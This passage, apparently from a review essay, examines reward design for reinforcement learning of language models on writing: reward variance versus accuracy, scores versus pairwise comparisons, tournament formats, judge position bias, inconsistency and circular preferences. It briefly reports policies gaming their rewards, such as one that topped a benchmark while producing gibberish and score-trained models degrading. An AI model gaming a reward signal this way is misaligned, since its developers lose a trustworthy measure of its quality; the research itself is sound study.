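Razin and colleagues then tested the idea on real language models, using an existing reward model to stand in for true quality. They trained five other reward models, which ranked the policy's own drafts correctly between 59% and 66% of the time. They made one more by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing their order. This model ranked every pair correctly, but it raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain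 in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own drafts. These correlations are rough because there were only a handful of reward models, and the negative one is partly due to the model with the shrunken gaps.

In the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on true quality, but that lead didn't last. Over longer training, the gains in true quality from the imperfect models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed, so a reward model's accuracy matters more in longer runs.

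GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation, which would turn the four tiny values into +1.07, +0.53, 0 and −1.60. That solves the problem if the scores are exact, but if scoring the same texts again would change them by 0.05, their order is mostly luck. Razin and colleagues warn that enlarging the rewards enlarges the noise too, and in their preliminary experiments doing so didn't change the results. Their main runs used an algorithm without the division, so the theorem applies to GRPO mainly through this noise.

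There is some evidence that the noise is large enough to matter. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, had a judge score the same group of answers repeatedly. On their example prompt, repeated scores of the same answer varied about as much as scores of different answers. They call the problem discriminative collapse. As the policy improves, its answers become more alike and their scores fall into a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1, while the noise remains.

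### A more accurate judge that trained a worse policy

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same thing happening with rubrics in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They compared three ways of getting a verdict on each criterion from a Qwen model. Either the model writes its verdict, a program compares the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No", or a small classifier called a *probe* reads the verdict from the model's internal activations without the model writing anything. They fitted the probes to labels from GPT-4o, then trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy on science questions several times, taking the reward either from written verdicts or from probes on models of different sizes.

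| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers | Spread of rewards within a group | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model | 0.835 | 0.032 | 0.643 |
| Probe on an 8-billion-parameter model | 0.864 | 0.0005 | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts from an 8-billion-parameter model | 0.609 | 0.102 | 0.594 |

The policy scored 0.232 before training. The larger probe agreed most with GPT-4o on fixed answers but trained the worst of these three policies. Late in training, the larger probe gave nearly every draft full marks. The smaller probe's scores were also high, but they still varied within a group.

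Spread alone doesn't explain the order of the three policies, since the written verdicts varied most but the policy trained on them came second. Those verdicts were also much less accurate. The gap between first and second place is small compared with the uncertainty in each score, and the spreads come from only eight groups of drafts per judge. The result for the larger probe is clearer and fits the theorem well.

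A reward model can also fail by separating drafts widely but inaccurately. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four publicly available reward models. One produced the largest reward variance for every policy and the largest rise in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, so true quality didn't rise to match. No reward model was best for every policy, because how far a reward separates drafts depends on which drafts the policy writes. A ranking of judges that ignores the policy can therefore mislead a developer. Similarly, among judges that Liu and colleagues trained, those that reason before scoring agreed with the reference judge only slightly better than those that don't, but the two kinds trained very different policies.

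Motwani and colleagues put the two requirements into one formula. Let a judge choose between two drafts by the same policy. The expected gain in quality over taking a single draft is

gain = μ × ν

where μ is the average difference in quality between two drafts and ν is the judge's edge over a coin toss, with more weight on pairs that differ more. If two drafts differ by 0.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge picks the better one six times in ten, the gain is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. They prove that when a policy learns from win rates in very small steps, its average quality rises in proportion to this gain. Both factors have to be positive. A policy that writes the same story eight times learns nothing from the best judge in the world.

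The μ in this formula is the spread in real quality, whereas Razin and colleagues' variance is the spread in rewards. Scores can give the same reward to responses that differ in quality. Comparisons guarantee a spread in rewards, even among responses that are equally good.

### Scoring and comparing with the rest held fixed

The most direct test on fiction writing comes from the same paper by Motwani and colleagues. Their method, Rubric Curriculum RL, makes two changes to ordinary rubric training, and they tested each change without the other.

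The first change is that the judge, the frozen copy of the starting policy described earlier, compares every pair among eight drafts on one criterion at a time. Each draft gets a reward for that criterion based on its win rate.

The second change is to introduce the criteria gradually. Training starts with a single criterion, whether the story does what the prompt asked. After 100 steps it adds a coherent plot, after 200 steps believable characters, and so on through tension, pacing and dialogue until originality arrives as the thirteenth criterion at step 1,200. The newest criterion always has half of the weight, and the k − 1 older ones share the other half equally:

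w_newest = 1/2, w_older = 1 / (2(k − 1))

At step 250 there are three criteria, so character has a weight of 1/2 and prompt and plot have 1/4 each. In a group of four, a story that wins every comparison on character, two of three on plot and one of three on the prompt gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 1/3 = 0.75. By the end, each older criterion has a weight of 1/24. This weighting is meant to help the policy learn which behavior earns the reward.

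Motwani and colleagues support this by calculating that a single verdict covering K equally important criteria carries only about 1/K² as much information about any one of them as a verdict on that criterion alone. With thirteen criteria, that is less than 1%. The calculation is a reason to judge one criterion at a time, and it would apply to scores as well as comparisons.

A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters was trained for up to 1,300 steps on 200 story prompts. GPT-5.2 then compared its stories with the untrained model's on a test called FictionBench, and the first column shows the win rates. The other columns show results from two public writing benchmarks, also judged by GPT-5.2.

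| Reward | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3, win rate | Creative Writing v3, Elo | LechMazur, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | – | 1000 | 77.0 |
| Scores, full rubric | 57.5% | 61.1% | 1210 | 80.3 |
| Scores, random criteria left out | 65.7% | 55.4% | 1166 | 80.9 |
| Scores, criteria added gradually | 55.7% | 61.4% | 1357 | 79.6 |
| Comparisons, full rubric | 69.6% | 68.2% | 1195 | 82.0 |
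| Comparisons, criteria added gradually | 73.9% | 69.3% | 1577 | 80.9 |

On FictionBench, comparing instead of scoring adds 12 points when the judge uses the full rubric from the start and 18 points when the criteria are added gradually. Adding criteria gradually gains 4 points with comparisons but loses 2 with scores, so most of the improvement in this test comes from comparing. The Creative Writing win rates show a similar pattern, with a gap of seven or eight points.

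These figures have wide margins of error because a FictionBench result rests on only 40 pairs of stories. GPT-5.2 judged each pair seven times, which reduces the judge's noise, but a win rate near 70% still has a standard error of about seven points. The 4 points attributed to the gradual rubric could easily be due to chance. The gap between the full method and plain scoring is more reliable, because Motwani and colleagues repeated both with five random seeds. The full method reached about 75%, while scoring levelled off between 55% and 65%. They also tried nine learning rates for the scoring baseline and reported the best result, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the gap.

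### Results that don't favour the full method

On LechMazur, which checks whether a story includes ten required elements, comparisons with the full rubric did best, and the gradual rubric lowered the result from 82.0 to 80.9. On the Elo ratings, comparisons with the full rubric did slightly worse than scores. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the full method's stories to the untrained model's in 59.2% of pairs, but when it graded stories one at a time against a rubric, it gave the full method 40.0 and the untrained model 40.8.

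Comparison-trained policies do best on tests that are also comparisons. On tests that mark each story alone, policies trained with different rewards score within a point or two of each other. Comparative tests may be more sensitive to real differences, but a policy could also learn to write stories that look good next to another one.

Leaving out criteria at random was a simple alternative to comparisons. On FictionBench, it raised the win rate of the policy trained on ordinary scores from 57.5% to 65.7%, closing most of the gap with the policy trained on comparisons, but it lowered the win rate on Creative Writing. Part of the benefit of comparisons may therefore come from giving the policy a target that keeps changing.

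The details of the gradual rubric seem to matter little. Motwani and colleagues had ordered the criteria from basic craft to style, but three random orders gave win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%, equal to or better than the deliberate order. Weighting all active criteria equally instead of favouring the newest gave 72.1%. However, adding a penalty for drifting away from the starting model cut the win rate to 50.5%, almost no improvement over the untrained model.

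In the one test with human judges, three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model had written which, and preferred the trained policy's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. The preference was weakest for coherence, at 61.5%. This is better evidence of improved writing than most papers in this field offer. However, the other story always came from the untrained model, so the test can't show whether using comparisons as the training signal caused the improvement.

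Larger models improved more. After training, the 0.6-billion-parameter model won 54.6% of comparisons with its starting version, while the 14-billion-parameter model won 75.2%. This is what one would expect if the frozen judge's skill limits how much a model can improve. Training didn't make the 4-billion-parameter model as good as the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, but it raised the smaller model's win rate in that comparison from 12.1% to 40.0%.

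### Keeping the drafts different

Motwani and colleagues chose 100 steps after training policies on one criterion each, such as plot or character, for 200 steps. The win rate on that criterion kept rising, but the win rate for the story as a whole rose until about step 100 and then fell. Evidently, a policy rewarded only for plot writes better stories for a while, then improves its plots at the expense of everything else. A fixed interval is still crude, since training on some criteria presumably improves the whole story for longer than training on others. Motwani and colleagues suggest detecting the turning point automatically.

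The gradual rubric had a clearer effect on variety than on win rates. *Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible next words, so it falls as the writing becomes more predictable. By the end of training, entropy was at 73% of its initial value with full-rubric scores and 93% with comparisons and the gradual rubric. Comparisons alone don't explain the difference, because when they were used with the full rubric, entropy had already fallen to 83% after 300 steps.

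The stories support this. A measure of repeated phrases was 11.5 for the untrained model, 13.6 for the model trained on scores and 7.5 for the full method. Some stories from the score-trained model also contained stray non-English tokens. One opening had a string of symbols in place of the name of a reporter's employer.

Less variety can also hinder learning, because it usually lowers μ in the formula above and gives the judge less to compare. Variety may therefore explain why the full method was still improving after 1,000 steps. With scores, the training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the untrained model did not rise consistently. The average win-rate reward can't rise in this way because it is always 1/2 within a group.

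### Criteria that a judge can tick off

The same method gave a different result in medicine. Motwani and colleagues trained the model on HealthBench with thirteen general criteria, such as factual correctness and recognising an emergency, and added another every 50 steps. The second column covers the part of HealthBench whose criteria several physicians had checked.

| Reward | Gain, full HealthBench | Gain, checked criteria |
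|---|---|---|
| Scores, full rubric | +8.3% | +7.5% |
| Scores, rubric written for each conversation | +13.5% | +10.5% |
| Scores, criteria added gradually | +13.4% | +23.9% |
| Comparisons, criteria added gradually | +14.6% | +25.4% |

On medical tasks, comparing adds only 1.2 and 1.5 points, and the gradual rubric accounts for most of the gain. Motwani and colleagues attribute this to medical criteria being easier to verify. A judge checking whether a reply lists a treatment's side effects gives nearly the same answer each time, so an absolute score is steady and a comparison adds little. Whether a story has a clear plot depends more on the judge's standard for clarity.

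The explanation is plausible, and it fits Gunjal and colleagues' success with scores on medical questions. Their test, HealthBench, may have contributed to that success, since it also marks each answer alone against a list. No run combined comparisons with a full rubric from the start, so it is unclear what comparing would have achieved by itself. For a developer, the choice between scores and comparisons depends more on the criterion than on the subject. A score suits a criterion like "Mentions Elena by name", but a comparison is probably better for "Would comfort her son".

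### What a preference leaves out

Xie and colleagues make a general argument for scores. If a judge has marked two answers against every criterion, anyone can add up the marks to see which answer wins, but no one can work out the marks from the winner alone. In their example, a rubric asks for a correct final answer and for supporting reasoning. An answer may meet the first criterion and fail the second, which a bare preference doesn't show. Labels for each criterion therefore carry more information, and they let a developer see why a draft did badly.

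The argument is correct about a single overall preference but weaker against the newer systems, because Motwani and colleagues' judge gives a verdict on each criterion and the Open Rubric System's judge also rates how much better one draft is. Yes-or-no labels lose a different kind of information. Two condolence letters may both recall something specific about Elena, one dully and the other memorably, and receive identical labels, which then can't show which letter is better. In one of Xie and colleagues' own tests, the probe's totals tied on 287 pairs that GPT-4o had separated, even though the probe gives probabilities rather than yes-or-no labels.

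Xie and colleagues also tested how well each kind of judge ranks pairs of answers. On general questions, their small probe chose the right answer 92.4% of the time. The better of two models built for comparisons scored 57.5%, even after excluding the many replies that the program couldn't parse. But the test favored the probe, because the right answer was the one with the higher total of GPT-4o's criterion labels, which the probe had learned to reproduce. The study's strongest evidence comes from science questions, and the researchers warn that new domains such as dialogue may need further calibration and checks.

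A second objection starts from the very property that makes comparisons attractive. They force a spread. If four stories are equally good, or four early drafts equally hopeless, a judge that must name a winner will still produce winners. Take the extreme case in which it tosses a coin for each pair. The standard deviation of a draft's win rate is then

1 / (2√(G − 1))

With four drafts, the spread is 0.29 when the verdicts are random and 0.37 when the judge has a clear and consistent ranking, so random verdicts produce more than three quarters of the spread of perfect ones. The figures are 0.19 and 0.33 with eight drafts, and 0.13 and 0.31 with sixteen. The spread from random verdicts falls faster because more of them average out.

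How much harm random verdicts do depends on how the algorithm processes the win rates. An algorithm that only subtracts the mean, such as Motwani and colleagues', makes smaller updates when the verdicts are random, especially in large groups. Dividing by the standard deviation undoes this reduction, and so does replacing the win rates with ranks, because ranks are always evenly spaced. Allowing ties would help if the judge used them reliably.

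Random verdicts still don't push the model in any consistent direction, so they waste computation more than they damage the writing. Weak drafts can also differ in quality. Zhang and colleagues used comparisons to train a model on a travel-search task. It scored 0 at first and reached 71% within 160 steps, so the judge must have found some failed attempts better than others.

### The price of a comparison

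A group of G drafts contains G(G − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the group roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Comparing every pair of eight drafts in both orders takes 56 verdicts and, since the judge reads two drafts for each verdict, 112 readings. Scoring each draft on its own takes eight verdicts and eight readings.

Judging one criterion at a time multiplies the number of verdicts. In the last phase of Motwani and colleagues' training, 28 pairs and 13 criteria make 364 verdicts per prompt, even without judging each pair again in reverse order. Liu and colleagues trained mainly with scores because comparisons need much more computation.

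*Writing-Zero* compares each draft with a single reference draft, which requires the fewest comparisons, G − 1 for a group of G drafts. But if two stories both beat the reference, the method doesn't show which is better. A tournament uses a few more comparisons to find out. Zhang and colleagues, at the Chinese company Alibaba, tried five tournament formats on groups of eight answers.

In their *single-reference* format, the policy writes one answer without randomness, and the judge compares each of the other seven with it. The judge scores both answers in each comparison, so this format can roughly rank the seven, which Writing-Zero's win-or-loss verdicts can't. A *Swiss* tournament runs for a fixed number of rounds and pairs answers with the same win-loss record. In *double elimination*, an answer drops out after two losses.

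The format that they recommend is a *seeded knockout*. It begins with the single-reference round and uses the results to seed the answers from first to eighth. The first seed then meets the eighth, the second meets the seventh, and so on, and the loser of each match goes out. Seeding keeps the best two answers from meeting in the first round, where one of them would finish level with the weakest. An answer's rank depends on how far it gets, with its average score so far as the tie-break. The reward is

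r = 1 − rank / (G − 1)

where the winner's rank is 0, so the winner gets 1 and the last answer gets 0.

A separate policy was trained with each format on travel planning. Before reinforcement learning, the model's win rate against answers by a stronger commercial model was 16.4%, with two language models as judges.

| Format | Comparisons for 8 drafts | Comparisons for 16 drafts | Win rate, groups of 8 |
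|---|---|---|---|
| Single reference | 7 | 15 | 27.8% |
| Swiss | 12 | 32 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 30 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 120 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout gets nearly the full benefit of comparing all pairs with half the comparisons, or a quarter of them in groups of 16. The judge reads each pair in both orders, so there are twice as many verdicts as comparisons. Swiss tournaments were disappointing, although Motwani and colleagues suggest them as a way to run their own method with fewer comparisons, because in theory they can recover the full ranking.

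The results behind these averages vary considerably by task. The single reference beat every other format except double elimination at comparing means of transport, while the seeded knockout trailed all pairs by 6 points on route planning and led it by 4 on local search. With 50 test questions per task, differences of this size may be due to chance. The experiment still suggests that a judge can skip many comparisons without obvious harm.

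It may even be worth using the comparisons saved to judge more drafts. With groups of 16, the seeded knockout's win rate rose to 41.8%. That takes 30 comparisons per prompt, almost the same as comparing all pairs among eight drafts, which reached 32.9%. The policy has to write twice as many drafts, but when judgements are long, drafting may take less compute than judging.

With the same judge model and rubric, GRPO on pointwise scores did far worse, leaving the travel win rate at its starting value of 16.4%. Zhang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on writing tasks and averaged its results across three writing benchmarks.

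| Reward | Average of three writing benchmarks | Literature and arts |
|---|---|---|
| None (after imitation training only) | 72.2 | 63.7 |
| Scores, with GRPO | 73.6 | 66.8 |
| Seeded knockout | 80.3 | 75.0 |

This is the largest advantage for comparisons reported in any study of writing so far. However, the scoring judge saw only the final answer, while the comparing judge could also read the reasoning that led to it, so some of the gain may come from judging the plan as well as the prose. The literature figures come from WritingBench, on which a policy that sometimes produced gibberish had once scored highest. Motwani and colleagues' smaller experiment is the better guide to how comparing affects fiction, and it found an advantage over scoring of 7 to 18 points of win rate.

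## Verdicts that contradict one another

A win-rate reward ranks four stories cleanly only when the judge's six pairwise verdicts fit a single order, and often they don't. The judge may pick whichever of two stories comes first in the prompt. It may give different verdicts on the same prompt. It may also pick A over B, B over C, and C over A. These faults differ a good deal in how often they occur and how they affect the reward.

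### Swapping the order

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the measurement closest to training conditions in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* They had one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write six answers to each of 650 questions. Thirteen judges compared every pair of answers to a question in both orders, with ties allowed. The most consistent judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed its verdict when the order was swapped on 25% of pairs, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 57%. When the six answers came from models of very different strength, those rates fell to 7% and 22%, so a judge's consistency on easy pairs is a poor guide to its consistency on drafts by one policy.

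A more capable judge isn't always more consistent. GPT-5 Chat gave contradictory verdicts on 44% of the hard pairs, and a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters did so on 39%. The rate was 33% for twenty graduate students on a sample of 50 questions, but a different student judged each order of a pair, so this rate also includes ordinary disagreement between people.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, examined which position judges favour. Four models summarised 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, all to about the same length, and four judges had to pick the better summary in each pair. Swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of the choices, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. With the article above the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first on 52% of pairs and whichever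 came second on 1%. With the article below them, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

Some judges favor the answer shown first more clearly than others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first answer won most of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. It won most of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on only 17, a result that chance could explain. A developer therefore has to measure the bias for the judge and the prompt that the training run will use.

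Zarei and colleagues suggest that when a judge can't tell which of two texts is better, its verdict depends on the texts' positions. The contrast between Feng and colleagues' easy and hard pairs fits this explanation. The summaries fit it less well, because the pairs whose verdicts flipped were hardly more alike than the others, with an average similarity of 0.876 against 0.868. But that measure compares meaning, and two texts with similar meanings can differ in quality.

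### A judge that leans towards the first draft

Suppose a judge compares the drafts properly four times in five and otherwise picks the first one. When two drafts are equally good, it picks the first with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the program shuffles the order, each draft comes first half the time and wins with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, so the bias favors neither draft.

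Now suppose A is better than B, and the judge sees this whenever it compares them properly. A wins every time it comes first and 80% of the time it comes second, or 90% overall. For four stories with a clear ranking, the expected win rates change from 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0 to

0.90, 0.63, 0.37, 0.10

The order is the same, but the gaps are a fifth smaller. Because one verdict in ten is wrong, the unfinished story will beat a finished one in some groups. Dividing by the standard deviation restores the size of the gaps but also enlarges the noise.

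Real position bias is less even than this. It mostly affects verdicts on drafts of similar quality, so D would still lose nearly every time, while A, B and C would become harder to tell apart. When position alone decides a verdict, shuffling the order gives each draft half a win on average. A judge that reverses itself on half of all pairs therefore wastes about half of its comparisons, but the reversals don't teach the policy to write in any particular way.

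Showing the drafts in a fixed order is riskier. If a program always showed the reference draft first, this judge would give every equally good draft an average reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. GRPO would cancel this offset by subtracting the group's mean, but the algorithm in *Writing-Zero* would not.

Jia and colleagues found position bias twice while building the judge for *Writing-Zero*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the judge's first training examples, gave the higher score to the first text about 60% of the time. The judge trained on those examples favoured the second text, even though the examples had to be correct in both orders. After reinforcement learning, the judge chose the first text about half the time on average. This is to be expected, because the better text came first in half of the training examples and favouring either position reduced the judge's reward.

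The share of verdicts favouring the first text still swung from batch to batch, so they weighted correct verdicts in the judge's training. If 60 of 100 verdicts in a batch favour the first text, a correct verdict for a first text counts 40/50 = 0.8 times as much as usual, and a correct verdict for a second text counts 60/50 = 1.2 times as much. The swings became visibly smaller.

A judge's verdicts can average one half and still change when the order is swapped. When the article was placed below the summaries, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120b chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 11% of Zarei and colleagues' pairs, and whichever came second on 12%. The judge looks balanced on average, but it reversed itself on nearly a quarter of the pairs. Jia and colleagues report the average and its variation, but not how often the finished judge reversed itself.

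### Asking the same question again

Some of these reversals are due to chance, not position. Zarei and colleagues sent each judge identical prompts three times for 50 of the articles. From one pass to the next, GPT-4o-mini changed 2% to 3% of its choices and DeepSeek-V3.1 about 4%. The two judges that reason before answering, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b, changed 11% to 15%. A judge that changes 15% of its answers on identical prompts will also change about 15% when the order is swapped, so chance could account for more than half of GPT-OSS-120b's reversals, though it explains very few of DeepSeek-V3.1's.

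Setting the temperature (the amount of randomness in the choice of words) to zero doesn't stop a judge from contradicting itself. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that, at this setting and with fixed model versions, one judge still changed about 2.9% of its verdicts between runs. The judge was comparing answers from two models of clearly different strength, so verdicts on closer pairs would probably have changed more often. *Rating Roulette* (2025) tested three judges on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, and reports that the most reliable one, a Qwen 3 model, gave the same judgement in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

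A judge's scores also vary when it rates the same response again. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each response at a temperature of 0.7, and at least one rating in five differed from the most common one. If four stories all deserve a 7 and each score has a 20% chance of being something else, all four will get a 7 in only 0.8⁴ = 41% of groups. In nearly all the other groups, the algorithm will treat equally good stories as if they differed in quality.

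When a judge compares two drafts, random variation between repeated verdicts has much the same effect as position bias when the order is shuffled. It shrinks the better draft's lead without reversing it.

A judge's scores can also contradict its own comparisons. *TrustJudge* (2025) uses the term "score-comparison inconsistency" for cases where a judge scores A higher than B but prefers B when it sees the two together. On Feng and colleagues' hard pairs, most judges' scores and comparisons agreed only about 30% to 40% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreed on 33% of the hard pairs and 69% of the easy ones. Ties probably explain part of this, because similar answers often get equal scores while a comparison usually produces a winner. Even so, a developer who switches from scores to comparisons with the same judge and rubric is in effect changing the reward on most close pairs.

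### Preferences that run in a circle

A circle can arise without any noise. Suppose a judge cares equally about the ending, the prose and the tension of the three finished lighthouse stories, and ranks them like this:

| | Ending | Prose | Tension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A (the log entry) | C (the explained ending) | B (the storm) |
| Middle | B | A | C |
| Worst | C | B | A |

Suppose draft A beats draft B on ending and prose, B beats draft C on ending and tension, and C beats A on prose and tension. If the judge always picks the draft that wins on more criteria, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) built test data in a similar way, by finding answers that each beat another on a different criterion.

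How often this happens depends on which answers are compared and how many. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had judges compare every pair among four answers to a prompt and found a circle in 5.0% of groups for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce one in 62.5% of groups, so these judges are far from random. But the answers came from a benchmark with one good answer and three worse ones for each prompt. Four drafts by a single policy are harder to separate, and larger groups contain more trios that could form a circle (56 in a group of eight, compared with four in a group of four).

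Judges' preferences form circles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) more often when the texts are similar. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested older judges on answers from trios of chatbots. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4% of prompts when the three chatbots differed clearly in strength and on 8% when they were close. GPT-3.5 Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 21% to 23% of prompts, regardless of the gap in strength.

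Most circles seem to be by-products of the other two faults. Zarei and colleagues kept only the trios of summaries in which every verdict stayed the same when the order was swapped. This left between 117 and 365 of 800 trios, and at most 1.7% of those formed a circle. Feng and colleagues' results also suggest this. They counted how many of the 30 verdicts on each question would have to change to give a consistent ranking, and the average for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 4.1. Its verdicts differed between the two orders for 25% of the 15 pairs, which accounts for at least 3.75 of those changes and leaves about 0.3 for everything else. This may miss some circles, because when the two orders give different verdicts, a ranking can agree with either.

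Xu and colleagues still found some circles on prompts where GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts didn't depend on the order. A few probably reflect real trade-offs like the one in the table.

### What a circle does to the reward

Suppose the three finished stories form this circle and all of them beat D. A, B and C each win two of their three comparisons, so each has a win rate of 0.67, while D's is 0. Training still discourages unfinished stories, but it now encourages the log entry and the sermon equally. The sermon's advantage is now +1/6, up from −1/6 with a consistent judge. If the group held only the three stories in the circle, every advantage would be zero.

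With a single random reference, as in *Writing-Zero*, the rewards depend on which story the algorithm draws:

| Reference | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| B | +1 | – | −1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | +1 | – | −1 |
| D | +1 | +1 | +1 | – |

The three stories are level again when their scores are averaged over all the draws, but in any one group the algorithm may reward the sermon and penalise the storm, or do the reverse. The draw can hide a difference between two drafts even when the judge is consistent, but it can put the worse draft ahead only when the judge's verdicts form a circle. Xu and colleagues saw a related effect when they ranked 20 chatbots by their win rates against a fixed opponent. Only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank with every opponent.

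Liu and colleagues try to remove circles from the verdicts before computing the reward. Their program finds an order that fits most of the verdicts, deletes those that contradict it, and scores each draft by its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. This takes under a millisecond, which is negligible compared with the time spent judging.

Whether deleting a verdict helps depends on the kind of circle. Suppose the verdicts fit the order A, B, C, D except that D beats A. Every circle then includes that verdict, and deleting it gives rewards of +2, +1, −1 and −2, a sensible ranking. In the circle of three finished stories, nothing in the verdicts shows which one is wrong. The program has to choose arbitrarily, which turns a draw between A, B and C into a meaningless ranking.

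In training, the repair made little difference to writing. Each figure in the table averages five runs, and the creative score comes from the writing part of Arena-Hard.

| Policy and reward | Arena-Hard, overall | Arena-Hard, creative | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters, scores | 48.4 | 52.9 | 8.12 |
| Same, win rates | 51.6 | 58.8 | 8.44 |
| Same, win rates after repair | 52.9 | 58.3 | 8.56 |
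| Qwen, 8 billion parameters, scores | 50.2 | 55.9 | 7.86 |
| Same, win rates | 51.9 | 59.1 | 8.39 |
| Same, win rates after repair | 52.5 | 59.7 | 8.37 |

On creative writing, moving from scores to win rates gained three to six points, while repairing the circles lost half a point in one case and gained about half a point in the other. Circles are too rare in these groups to matter much. A low rate of circles also isn't a good target in itself. Of the four judging prompts tested, the one with the fewest circles (2.3%) was the least accurate. It led the judge to declare more ties, which lowered accuracy and reduced circles, since ties can't form a circle of wins.

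### When there is no ranking to recover

If some circles are genuine, no single score can describe them, because a score that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C, whatever formula or network produced it. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes this as scalar rewards imposing a total ordering on preferences. The problem is more serious for groups of readers than for one judge. Each reader may have a consistent ranking, but if the three columns of the table above belong to three readers instead of three criteria, the majority's preferences form a circle. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) discusses this case, known as the Condorcet paradox.

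Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the score and train a model that takes two texts and predicts the probability that people prefer one to the other. They then look for the policy

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a text from policy π beats a text from a rival policy π′. In words, π* is the policy that does best against its most dangerous rival. Two players who both use it are at a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither can gain by changing strategy, and no rival can beat π* more than half the time.

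Their example of three kinds of reader also applies to the stories. Suppose 35% of readers prefer A to B, another 35% prefer B to C, and 30% prefer C to A, and that each group is indifferent about the other pairs. A then beats B 67.5% of the time, B beats C 67.5% of the time, and C beats A 65% of the time. A has a slightly better average record than the others, so a policy that maximises a single score would write only A, and a policy that always wrote C would beat it 65% of the time. The equilibrium policy writes A and C 35% of the time each and B 30% of the time. If the groups changed slightly in size, the score-maximising policy might switch entirely to another story, while the equilibrium policy would barely change.

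A draft's win rate within its group estimates its chance of beating the current policy, so training on win rates already resembles this game, with the policy playing against itself. Plain self-play can cycle without settling. When the policy writes mostly A, training moves it toward C, which beats A, and then toward B, which beats C. Munos and colleagues train the policy against a blend of its current and starting versions. They prove that this converges to an equilibrium when the policy stores a separate probability for every answer and the objective includes a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) is a later method for finding the same kind of equilibrium.

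When Munos and colleagues trained policies to write summaries, a version that blended in a little of the starting policy beat plain self-play 59% of the time and a policy trained on a conventional reward model 60% of the time, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. They caution that the second comparison isn't fair, because the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality. The added complexity probably helps little with a single judge whose circular verdicts mostly disappear once order effects are removed. The case for it is stronger when the preferences come from many readers who want different things.

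### Paying for steadier verdicts

The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and count a disagreement as a tie, worth half a win to each draft. This doubles the number of verdicts but gives the same average reward as judging each pair once in a random order, since a draft averages half a win either way when the order decides the verdict. The extra verdicts reduce noise, but a developer could instead use them to judge more drafts or more prompts. Judging both orders seems the better use of them when the order changes the verdict on half of the pairs, but a poor use when it does so on only a tenth.

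It also reduces circles, at least with a decent judge. In Xu and colleagues' tests, it cut GPT-4 Turbo's inconsistent trios by 17% to 44% compared with a random order, but slightly increased them for the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. The ties can produce other contradictions, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C. These do not harm a win-rate reward. If all three stories also beat D, the rewards for A, B, C and D are 0.83, 0.67, 0.50 and 0, which is a reasonable ranking.

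A verdict that stays the same after the swap can still be wrong. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with the reference answers in the JudgeBench benchmark. On pairs where the verdict didn't flip, the judges were right only 60% to 69% of the time. On pairs where it did, their verdicts in the original order were right 47% to 51% of the time. That figure is expected to be near 50%, because a judge that picks the same position in both orders is right exactly once. The paper also shows that a simple classifier can predict flips from a judge's internal activations during the first verdict. A developer with access to those activations could then request a second verdict only on doubtful pairs.

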